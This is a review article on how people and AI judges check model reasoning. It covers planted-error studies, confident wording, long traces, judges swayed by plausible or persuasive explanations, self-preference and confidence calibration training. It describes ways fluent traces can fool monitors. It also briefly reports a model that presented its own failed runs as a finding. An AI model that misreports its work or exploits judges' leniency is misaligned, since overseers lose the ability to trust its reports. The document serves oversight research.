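*Critical or Compliant?* reports the largest such experiment, with 800 participants. Each person read one chain of thought leading to a moral verdict on a scene in a picture. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

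The researchers had GPT-4V write the reasoning, checked that it had no errors, and then edited a sentence to create an omission, a contradiction, or a hallucination. As a made-up example, suppose the reasoning is that a man is taking a bicycle, it belongs to a neighbor who hasn't agreed, and taking it is therefore wrong. For an omission, they would delete the sentence about the neighbor and smooth over the gap. For a contradiction, they would change that sentence so that the neighbor had agreed, but leave the conclusion alone. For a hallucination, they would add a plausible detail that isn't in the picture, such as a cut lock on the ground.

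People reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction, 66% of those with a hallucination and 39% of those with an omission, compared with 15.5% of the clean chains. They could therefore tell flawed reasoning from clean reasoning, but did much worse when the flaw was a missing step (d′ was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for hallucinations and 0.75 for omissions). AI models given the same task also did worst on omissions. A reader can see a false statement on the page but has to work out that a premise is missing. Some omissions may also have been harmless because the missing step was too obvious to need stating.

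Reviewers judged 97.5% of a sample of the edited chains to be still coherent, which means people were looking for errors in text that read smoothly. The study didn't include clumsily written versions of the same arguments, so it can't show whether the smoothness made the errors harder to find.

Omissions also seem to be the most common flaw in model reasoning that experimenters haven't edited. The count behind this is uncertain, though, because the AI judge that produced it also flagged about 20% of clean chains when given the same prompt.

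### The verdict matters more than the steps

Half the participants saw a verdict that matched the dataset label, and half saw the opposite verdict. The table lists these as right and wrong, although the labels only record what most annotators thought.

| Reasoning | Reported an error: right verdict | Reported an error: wrong verdict | Trust (1–7): right verdict | Trust (1–7): wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
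| Clean | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

People trusted the system more when it gave invented facts and the right verdict (3.02) than when it gave clean reasoning and the wrong verdict (1.97). Invented facts still lowered trust by 1.4 points when the verdict was right, compared with a drop of 2.5 points when the reasoning was clean but the verdict was wrong.

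A wrong verdict also made people more willing to report errors of every kind, including ones that weren't there, but no better at telling flawed reasoning from clean. For contradictions, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 with a wrong verdict and 1.9 with a right one. It is reasonable to suspect the argument for a conclusion you reject, since it has probably gone wrong somewhere. But people check less when they like the conclusion, and with a right verdict they missed nearly half of the contradictions.

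Readers are least likely to question the reasoning behind a wrong answer when the answer seems right to them, which is also when they most need to check it. This makes visible reasoning less useful for exposing wrong answers.

### A confident tone

The researchers also varied the wording, using "might" and "perhaps" for a hedged tone and "definitely" and "obvious" for a confident one. People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, but their agreement and trust hardly changed.

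They conclude that a confident tone suppresses error detection. However, these percentages appear to include the clean chains, since they average 46% and the rate for flawed chains alone was about 58%. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. The effect was largest for omissions, so confident wording probably did hide some real errors, but how many is uncertain.

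Sun and colleagues varied tone more bluntly, ending the reasoning with a remark that the AI was certain of the answer, a remark that it was hesitant, or no remark. Their 68 participants each judged six answers to factual questions, half with sound reasoning and half with a planted flaw. People accepted 96% of the answers after a certain remark, 91% after none and 84% after a hesitant one. They accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning, a smaller difference than the 12 points between certain and hesitant remarks.

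These figures don't show that people overlooked the flaws, because the paper doesn't report how many people noticed them. In the Miami example, the answer is right whichever reasoning comes with it, so accepting it is correct.

The two studies also had different results for tone, which had no effect on trust in *Critical or Compliant?* but did in *Seeing the Reasoning*. This may be because everyone in *Seeing the Reasoning* saw all three kinds of remark and could compare them, while each person in the other study saw a single chain in a single tone. An explicit statement of certainty is also harder to miss than a few adverbs.

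### Does the layout help?

If people miss errors because the argument is hard to follow, a better layout might help. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of prompting GPT-5 to set out its reasoning. From 140 problems, they kept the 27 that GPT-5 solved correctly with all six prompts. They then planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the solutions to nine of these. In the error-finding task, each of the 50 students got one problem and saw all six layouts of its solution, some with an error and some without.

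| Layout | Noticed a planted error | Picked the right step | False alarms on clean reasoning | Voted most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer requested directly | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain step by step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several chains and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
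| Ordered subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| General template, then applied | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

In every layout, 92–96% of people noticed that something was wrong, counting those who answered "I cannot determine." People who picked a step nearly always picked the faulty one with plain step-by-step reasoning, compared with a little over half the time with a plan or a template.

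Lim and colleagues argue that people prefer layouts that serve them worse, but plans got only 13 of the 50 votes, and subproblems got 11, the same as plain reasoning. Plain reasoning had false alarms in 2 of 26 cases and subproblems in 5 of 24, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in picking the right step is too large to dismiss as chance, but for most layouts it depends on only six flawed solutions, so one error in an ambiguous place could account for much of it. For instance, a mistake in a plan may appear again when the model carries out the plan.

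They also warn that the preferred layouts combine high trust with little willingness to verify, but their ratings give this almost no support. On a scale from 1 (would definitely verify) to 5 (would not), plans averaged 2.64 and plain reasoning 2.44, each with a margin of error of about 0.4. Plain reasoning also got the highest rating for reliance.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that people caught more errors in interactive layouts than in plain text. Each of the 125 participants saw ten solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, most with a planted error, in one of four formats. People found 73.5% of the errors in plain text and 85.6% in an interactive diagram that linked each quantity to the ones it came from. They were also about seven seconds faster per problem with the diagram.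 In the other two interactive formats, they found 80.6% and 82.5%.

The results may be compatible, because the two teams changed different things. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each layout, so the reasoning also differed in length and wording. Zhou and colleagues kept the steps the same and changed how they appeared on the screen, which is a cleaner test of presentation. But their diagram came with several aids, including color-coded quantities and a summary of the problem, so it isn't clear which of them helped. Nine-tenths of the solutions in their pool were flawed, so the study also provides little evidence about false alarms.

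Changing when people see the reasoning may have little effect. Sun and colleagues showed it immediately, after a delay, or only when people pressed a button, and found no significant differences, although each group had only about 23 people.

### How people read hesitation

Planted-error experiments mostly use tidy arguments, but a raw trace also contains doubts and repeated checks. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from DeepSeek R1. Asked how much more money a girl needs to buy a $100 wallet, the model calculates $5, then adds up the sums again, rereads the question, and sets up an equation, getting $5 each time. A reader could take the repeated checks as a sign of care or of uncertainty.

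The researchers had 18 people read three traces, one as raw text and two in interactive diagrams that grouped and summarized the steps. Some participants said the repeated checks and hesitations made them doubt the answer more. Most of the others reported the opposite, but their comments were mainly about understanding the reasoning better, often because of the diagrams, so they don't quite show that people took the rechecking itself as a sign of care. The paper gives no counts for either group, and the traces had no planted errors.

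People also misjudged what share of a raw trace the model had spent on checking, typically by about 15 percentage points. With the diagrams, which displayed the share, the typical error was close to zero.

Some participants in *Seeing the Reasoning* said they valued seeing an AI correct itself. This has some basis, since corrections were associated with right answers in the small reasoning model that Nyandwi and colleagues studied. That basis doesn't extend to rechecking that finds nothing new, as in the trace about John Mylopoulos.

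### Experts and traces of thousands of tokens

Experts overseeing models on difficult work most need to check reasoning, and the traces can be very long. Felder and colleagues cite an average length of more than 15,000 tokens on mathematics questions for one small DeepSeek model. The reasoning in the planted-error experiments was far shorter, about four steps in one and four to seven in another, and the readers were students or online workers. There seems to be no controlled experiment on how well experts find errors in raw traces of thousands of tokens.

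The closest evidence is a case study in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). A domain expert with no background in AI examined a 97-step trace, using a tool that marks suspect steps and shows which later steps depend on them. She started at the final answer and followed the marked path back to a borrowing mistake in digit-by-digit arithmetic, which had produced impossible values in later steps. The case study shows that an expert can diagnose a long trace with the tool's help, but not how well she would have done without it.

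Experts may not read most of a long trace. Before their main study, Felder and colleagues watched four experts, three in machine learning and one in visualization, use early versions of their diagrams. All four read the summaries first and opened only the parts that interested them. This saves time, but they would probably miss an error in a part whose summary looks fine.

Showing people the whole trace isn't clearly better. *Explaining Too Much?* found that people given verbose traces from an open-weight model performed worse than people who saw only the answer. Summaries left performance unchanged but raised trust. In every condition, people greatly overestimated how well they had done, and this overestimation correlated more with how pleasant they found the interaction than with how much they trusted the model. The researchers consider this consistent with an effect of fluency, but the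 correlation doesn't establish that fluency caused the overestimation.

Longer traces would also produce more false alarms. Students wrongly objected to about 8% of the clean step-by-step solutions, which were about four steps long. At that rate per four steps, a reader would raise about two false alarms in an error-free 97-step trace.

Even an expert who finds a real error in a long trace still has to work out whether the answer depends on it. In a four-step solution, most steps matter to the answer, but a long trace contains many abandoned attempts. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) analyzes wrong steps in long traces from the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and QwQ. In R1's traces on competition mathematics, about 89% of the wrong steps were never used to reach the final answer. The share that carried through to the answer was 7.0% when one AI model labeled the steps and 1.1% when another did.

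## Are AI judges swayed by fluent reasoning?

Few people will check a trace of thousands of tokens, so developers often have another model, called an AI judge, do it. The judge decides whether an answer is correct, or which of two answers is better. Developers use judges to score models on tests, pick the best of several answers, and supply the reward in training, so a judge's mistakes can affect later models. The main attraction is cost. Feng, Wang and colleagues estimated in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) that a commercial model could make 19,500 comparisons of long answers in under an hour for less than $7. Human labelers would cost about $82,000, and one person reading around the clock would need about 100 days.

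### An answer alone or with its trace

A judge that can read the trace has more information, so it might judge better. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this with ten judges. They had a model answer 500 questions from each of several sets, then gave each judge the answers alone and, separately, the same answers with their traces. The judge could reply only "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so it couldn't write out its own reasoning first.

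One set was Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. The small model Qwen3-8B got only 23.2% of them right. The table shows five of the judges, giving the figure for the answer alone and then the figure with the trace. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the truth. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's percentages, counting "certain" as acceptance.

| Judge | Agreement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
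|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.0 → 0.7 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 75% → 85% | 19% → 57% | 1.5 → 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 1.7 → 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.9 → 1.6 |

Adding traces raised the Qwen3-8B judge's overall acceptance rate from 57.8% to 88.0%, mostly because it accepted more wrong answers. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is. The correct answer is Lisa Stelly. Although each sentence of the trace follows well enough from the one before, it puts the song on the wrong album, continues with "I believe her name is Amanda Kessel", and then repeats the claim as confirmed.

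Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell instead, from 43.0% to 18.8%, and its agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence, but weak ones are misled by it.

That gives Claude too much credit. More than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so almost any judge would have scored better by becoming stricter. Claude stopped accepting many wrong answers, but it also stopped accepting over a third of the right ones it had accepted before, and its d′ didn't improve. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same acceptance rates would have lowered its agreement from about 81% to 74%. (In Claude's defense, "uncertain" doesn't mean "wrong", and a trace full of guesses is a fair reason to be less sure.)

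The division into weak and strong judges doesn't predict susceptibility perfectly either. Tu and colleagues class GLM-4-Z1-32B as weak, but it had the highest agreement of all ten judges when it saw only the answer. Its agreement still fell 27 points when it could also read the trace.

Claude became even stricter with the trace on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several facts. The paper's table shows its acceptance rising from 73.0% to 85.0%, but those two figures and the two next to them are identical to the figures for Llama 3 8B, so they are almost certainly a copying error. Claude's actual acceptance rates can be calculated from the rest of its row. With the answer alone, Claude judged 84.6% of all answers correctly and wrongly rejected 6.0%, so it wrongly accepted the other 9.4%. Since 26.6% of all answers were right, it correctly accepted 20.6% (26.6 − 6.0),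 which brings its total acceptance to 30%. The same calculation with the trace gives about 5%. Claude then accepted fewer than one in five of the right answers, and its agreement with the truth fell to 78.4%.

### How the same shift can look like progress

In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, 94% of the answers were correct. Reasoning traces again made the Qwen3-8B judge accept more answers, from 74.0% to 99.0%, but this time its accuracy rose too, from 75.2% to 94.6%. That is close to the 94.0% it would have scored by accepting every answer.

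Qwen3-8B went from rejecting 112 of the 470 right answers to rejecting one, and from catching 18 of the 30 wrong answers to catching four. Its overall accuracy rose by 19 points. The change made it a better judge for estimating how well a model does at easy mathematics, but nearly useless for finding mistakes.

Tu and colleagues also built a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder mathematics problems, which removes this effect. On this set, the Qwen3-8B judge accepted 37 of the 70 wrong answers without the traces and 59 with them, and its agreement fell from 67.9% to 57.9%.

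### Traces from a stronger model

All of those answers came from Qwen3-8B, whose traces on factual questions often show uncertainty. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered Natural Questions instead, it got 46.4% right, and its traces misled all six judges that read them. The judges' agreement with the truth fell from between 76% and 90% when they saw only the answer to between 47% and 56% when they also saw the trace, which is hardly better than accepting every answer.

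Claude's acceptance rose from 48.8% to 69.8%, and its agreement fell from 90.0% to 55.8%. It accepted 63% of the wrong answers, up from 12%, but only 78% of the right ones, down from 92%. It became more lenient and also lost most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, with d′ falling from 2.6 to 0.4. Qwen3-8B's traces had hardly affected GPT-4o's verdicts, but GPT-4o now accepted 87% of the wrong answers, up from 17%.

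Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong, but they didn't test this. They also tested answers from two larger Qwen models, whose accuracy fell between Qwen3-8B's and DeepSeek's. Claude's acceptance of those answers fell by about 3 points when it saw the traces. The reversal therefore depends on DeepSeek alone, which may differ from the other models in more than skill.

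DeepSeek's traces did help on GSM8K. Without them, Claude wasn't sure of 204 of the 478 right answers, presumably because it had no room to do the arithmetic. With them, that number fell to 56, and it accepted six of the 22 wrong answers, up only from three. A judge can check the steps of a calculation as it reads them, but it has little to check when a trace just presents a fact as remembered.

### Newer judges

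None of these judges is recent. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges that accept images, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions were about medical scans, charts and pictures that tend to make models invent things. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 of them correctly and 96 incorrectly. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, with or without an explanation, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

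| Judge | Right answers accepted: alone | With chain of thought | Wrong answers accepted: alone | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 | 76.7% | 88.3% | 57.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3% | 97.6% | 59.4% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.9% | 96.4% | 59.4% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.5% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.4% | 78.6% | 71.9% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 86.9% | 38.5% | 36.5% |

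On average, a chain of thought raised the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 13.8 percentage points and the share of right answers by 11.6 points. Their bias (c) shifted towards acceptance by 0.45, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′). Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so looking only at accuracy would have missed the change. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in people who read explanations.

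Plausible explanations also reversed some verdicts that had seemed firm. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the answer 36–39% of the time after seeing a plausible explanation. It accepted the answer 10% of the time when shown empty filler instead, so random variation accounts for only part of the reversals.

Open models were the most affected. Of the six closed models, four accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, and two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted slightly fewer. With only 96 wrong answers, a change of a few points in a single judge means little. When the researchers repeated the test on another set of images, Luna also accepted more wrong answers with explanations, so Gemini 3.1 Pro is the better candidate for a judge that explanations don't sway.

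Some of this might be reasonable deference by judges that couldn't answer the questions themselves. The researchers therefore added 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, and paired them with wrong answers. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers when they came without an argument and 77% when they came with a persuasive one. This drop is smaller, but a persuasive argument shouldn't make a judge that knows the answer more likely to accept a wrong one.

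### What are the judges responding to?

Tu and colleagues tried to isolate fluency by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's traces, including one that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In another version they made most of the statements false, for example by changing the orbit to 100 days. The table gives the share of answers each judge accepted. This time 44.8% of the answers were right.

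| Judge | Normal trace | True statements at the start | True statements at the end | Mostly false statements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

The researchers conclude that fluency is a key reason why traces mislead judges, but every sentence they inserted is fluent. The insertions make the trace less relevant and less coherent, because a passage about the number of bones in the human body has nothing to do with the question. Such a passage might also suggest that the model has malfunctioned. To test fluency, the researchers would have had to keep the same steps and word them clumsily.

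The paper reports only how many answers the judges accepted in this test, so it isn't clear which judges improved. DeepSeek-V3.1 certainly wasn't a good judge, since it accepted only 1% of the answers when 44.8% were correct. It should have ignored the irrelevant statements.

In a comparison that helps explain the result, Cai and colleagues replaced the explanation with one written for a different question from the same field. The replacement presumably read about as smoothly, but all 14 judges became more inclined to reject answers, and the share of right answers they rejected rose by 31 percentage points. Generic filler that sounded like an explanation also made them slightly more inclined to reject. So fluent text isn't enough to persuade a judge unless it also supports the particular answer.

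Rhetoric doesn't seem to add much to that support. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 mini write arguments using 41 persuasion techniques, and on average these worked no better than a plain justification. Techniques that other models rated as more rhetorical were no better than less rhetorical ones at getting wrong answers accepted. These judges seem to be swayed more by one-sided support for an answer than by polish.

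### When the judge reasons first

A judge can also write its own chain of thought before giving a verdict, rather than only reading someone else's, and this generally helps. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off. The judges had to pick the better of two responses in RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better one is already known. The table shows their accuracy, where random guessing would score 50%.

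| Judge | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, thinking off | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, thinking on | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking off | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

The 4B model gained 10.5 points on average while using less than twice the computation. It was also less easily misled by length. When the researchers used another model to pad the worse response, the judge's verdicts were consistent 83% of the time with thinking on and 74% with it off.

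Even with thinking, the smallest model stayed below chance on hard chat and safety. On safety, a written list of criteria helped the 4B model more than thinking did, raising its accuracy to 95.3%. Whether a refusal is appropriate depends on someone else's policy, which a judge can't work out by thinking longer.

Feng and colleagues measured consistency instead of accuracy. They showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and checked whether the preference stayed the same. The hard comparisons used answers of similar quality from a single model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 13 judges they compared, was inconsistent in 25% of the hard comparisons and 7% of the easy ones. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, made it only slightly more consistent. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was inconsistent in 40% of the hard comparisons, compared with 47% for the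 ordinary DeepSeek-V3.

People aren't a much better standard here. Graduate students were inconsistent in 33% of the hard comparisons. That figure includes disagreements between students, because different students saw the two orders. Consistency also doesn't show that a judge is right, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

Unlike those two studies, Cai and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons first is harder to sway with someone else's reasoning. Explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when judges reasoned before their verdicts. In this test and others that changed the rating scale, the increase was 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main experiment. The increase was larger, 0.20 to 0.23, when the answer and explanation came as one continuous response, which is how chatbots usually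 write. Mei and colleagues also got mixed results when they asked models to review a trace for flaws.

### Judging their own work

Judges often have to assess text that they, or a closely related model, wrote, and a model can miss a serious fault in its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from tests of models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, do in their jobs. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge prone to the same mistake would probably accept that conclusion.

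Models also tend to rate their own writing and judgments above those of other models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that this may partly reflect real differences in quality. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that advanced capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

The preference may be partly for a style. Dataconomy describes an experiment in which GPT-4 and other models of its time chose between comparable products, papers or films, and tended to pick the one that an AI had described. A model also assigns a high probability to its own writing, which in that sense is unusually fluent for that model.

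Self-preference doesn't explain why traces mislead judges. Tu and colleagues had three Qwen3 models judge their own answers to Natural Questions, both immediately after writing them and as an outside judge given the answer and trace. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of the answers as their author and 61.7% as an outside judge. The gap was about as small for the 14B model, and the 32B model accepted slightly fewer answers as their author.

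## What brings confidence back in line with accuracy?

Training usually gives a reasoning model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so expressing doubt never increases its reward. If the model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. The average reward for guessing is the same whether the model's stated confidence is 20% or 95%.

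### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q, from 0 to 1, along with its answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. With y again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

Take an answer with a chance p of being right. The model receives 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p, so its expected reward is

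p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Once the model has chosen an answer, it can change only the last term, which is smallest when q = p, so it scores best by stating its true chance of being right. The other term, p², is larger for likelier answers, so the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The 20% guess now scores 0.04 on average if the model states 20% confidence and −0.52 if it states 95%. Guessing can still score slightly higher than a non-answer at zero confidence, which scores 0, but only if the model reports low confidence in the guess.

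Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding the correctness reward fixes this for the Brier penalty, but not for the logarithmic penalty that forecasters also use. Under the logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right, labeled 50%, would score 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a certainly wrong answer labeled 0%.

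The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then tested it on those questions and on six other sets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
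| Same, with a second model rating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness reward and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The stated confidence of the model trained only for correctness must have been nearly 100% almost every time, since its accuracy and its expected calibration error (ECE) add up to 100%. According to the paper, this kind of training hurts calibration, which is true on the other datasets. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose. Average confidence also rose, from about 93% to nearly 100%.

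That model was never trained to state its confidence, so it is a weak baseline. The second model, which learned to predict whether the first model's answers were right, is a fairer comparison. On HotpotQA, it did almost as well as the model trained with the penalty, but it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar questions. On mathematics, it had the same ECE and a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

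The penalty lowers accuracy on HotpotQA by about a point and lengthens the average response from 92 tokens to 249, because the model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis, the model kept most of the benefit, with an ECE of 0.09, and used 113 tokens. Asking the correctness-only model to write a similar analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward improved calibration much more than the extra reasoning did.

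An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers to the same question when at most one could be right. The method needs an answer key, which is missing for many of the questions where people most want reliable confidence estimates.

### Training only the confidence

In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a small model only on the tokens that state its confidence, not on its reasoning or answers. The model attempted each problem in a grade-school mathematics set ten times. If it was right seven times, they trained it to state 70% after its answer.

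In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, ECE on new problems of the same kind fell from 0.21 to 0.06, and AUROC rose from about chance (0.51) to 0.81. The model also checked its own work in 20% of its responses, up from less than 1.5%, although it was not explicitly trained to do this. It did so mostly when its confidence was low. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, and on harder competition problems from 41.2% to 56.6%.

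About two-thirds of the fall in ECE required no information about which problems were hard. When the researchers assigned the confidence labels at random, ECE was only 0.05 higher than with the correct labels. A model that gives 100% confidence too often can reduce its ECE just by giving it less often. The AUROC is better evidence that the model learned something about its own chances of being correct. But each label was assigned to a problem rather than to an individual answer, so the model may have learned mainly how hard each problem was.

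### Matching confidence to the argument

A reader sees the argument as well as the confidence, and Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, tried to make the two agree. An AI judge, which doesn't see the answer key, scores how well a chain of thought supports the model's answer. Call that score Q, and call the probability the model assigns to its answer C. With A = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

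R = A(1 + λT) − γ(1 − A)C − β max(C − Q, 0)

T is a bonus that is larger when support and confidence are both high and close together, and λ, γ and β are weights. The second term penalizes confidence in wrong answers, and the third penalizes confidence that exceeds the support.

A model can close the gap between C and Q by becoming less confident or by writing more convincing arguments. Google's Gemma 2 seems to have done the second on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

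| Gemma 2 on MedQA | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| Average confidence (accuracy plus ECE) | about 99% | about 98% |
| Judged support for the answer | 81.5% | 94.5% |
| Average gap between confidence and support | 18.3 points | 6.0 points |

The gap shrank by two-thirds, but the model was still about 98% confident while getting 44% of the questions wrong. The wrong answers must have averaged at least 87% for support, even if every right answer scored 100%. These arguments would give a reader more reason to be convinced than before, although the answers were hardly more likely to be right.

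The results were better on mathematics, where Gemma's ECE fell from 32% to 26%, while training on correctness alone reduced it only to 30%. A judge can check whether a calculation supports an answer, but a medical argument can be coherent and relevant and still lead to the wrong diagnosis. The experiment used only 200 training questions per set, and on MedQA the other two models were better calibrated after training on correctness alone.

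### Showing the model other answers

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, borrowed the idea of considering the opposite from the psychology experiments. Nine models answered factual questions and stated their confidence, first with only the question and then with four options, three of them plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o-mini.

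| Model and questions | Accuracy: question only | With options | ECE: question only | With options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA (hard) | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA (easy) | 89.7% | 95.6% | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4-turbo, TriviaQA | 90.4% | 95.4% | 0.025 | 0.048 |

GPT-4o's calibration error on SimpleQA fell from 0.450 to 0.037 mostly because the answer options made the questions easier. The options always included the right answer, and the prompt told the model so. Accuracy rose by 38 points, which brought it close to the model's confidence. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell from about 80% to between 70% and 77%. On TriviaQA, where accuracy had little room to rise, the two strongest models became slightly worse calibrated.

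In ordinary use, nobody can guarantee that a list of candidate answers includes the right one. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes a version that works without that guarantee. The model writes alternatives to its answer and rates its confidence in each candidate separately. Its confidence in the original answer is then divided by the total of all the ratings. Say it gives 90% to its answer and 80% and 70% to two rivals, when only one of the three can be true. The total is 240%, so the adjusted confidence is 90/240, or about 38%. The idea is that a model without the relevant knowledge will rate highly almost any plausible candidate it is shown, while a model with that knowledge will reject the rivals. Each rival requires an extra query, and the adjustment fails if the model rates one wrong answer highly and rejects the rest.

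### Making people think first, or check more cheaply

Similar remedies exist for human readers. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs meant to make people engage with a problem before following an AI's advice. People had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the designs may be least effective for the readers who most need them.

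Committing to an answer first isn't strong protection against a persuasive argument. Jones and colleagues studied students who had already answered and stated their confidence, yet many still let an assistant talk them out of a right answer. The experiment had no group that skipped the commitment, so it can't show whether committing helped a little.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats overreliance as a choice about whether checking the AI is worth the effort. If a mistake costs someone 25 cents and the AI is wrong one time in ten, checking an answer is worth at most 2.5 cents to her. In five studies, 731 people worked on mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation was easy to check. Higher pay for right answers also made people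 rely less on wrong advice.

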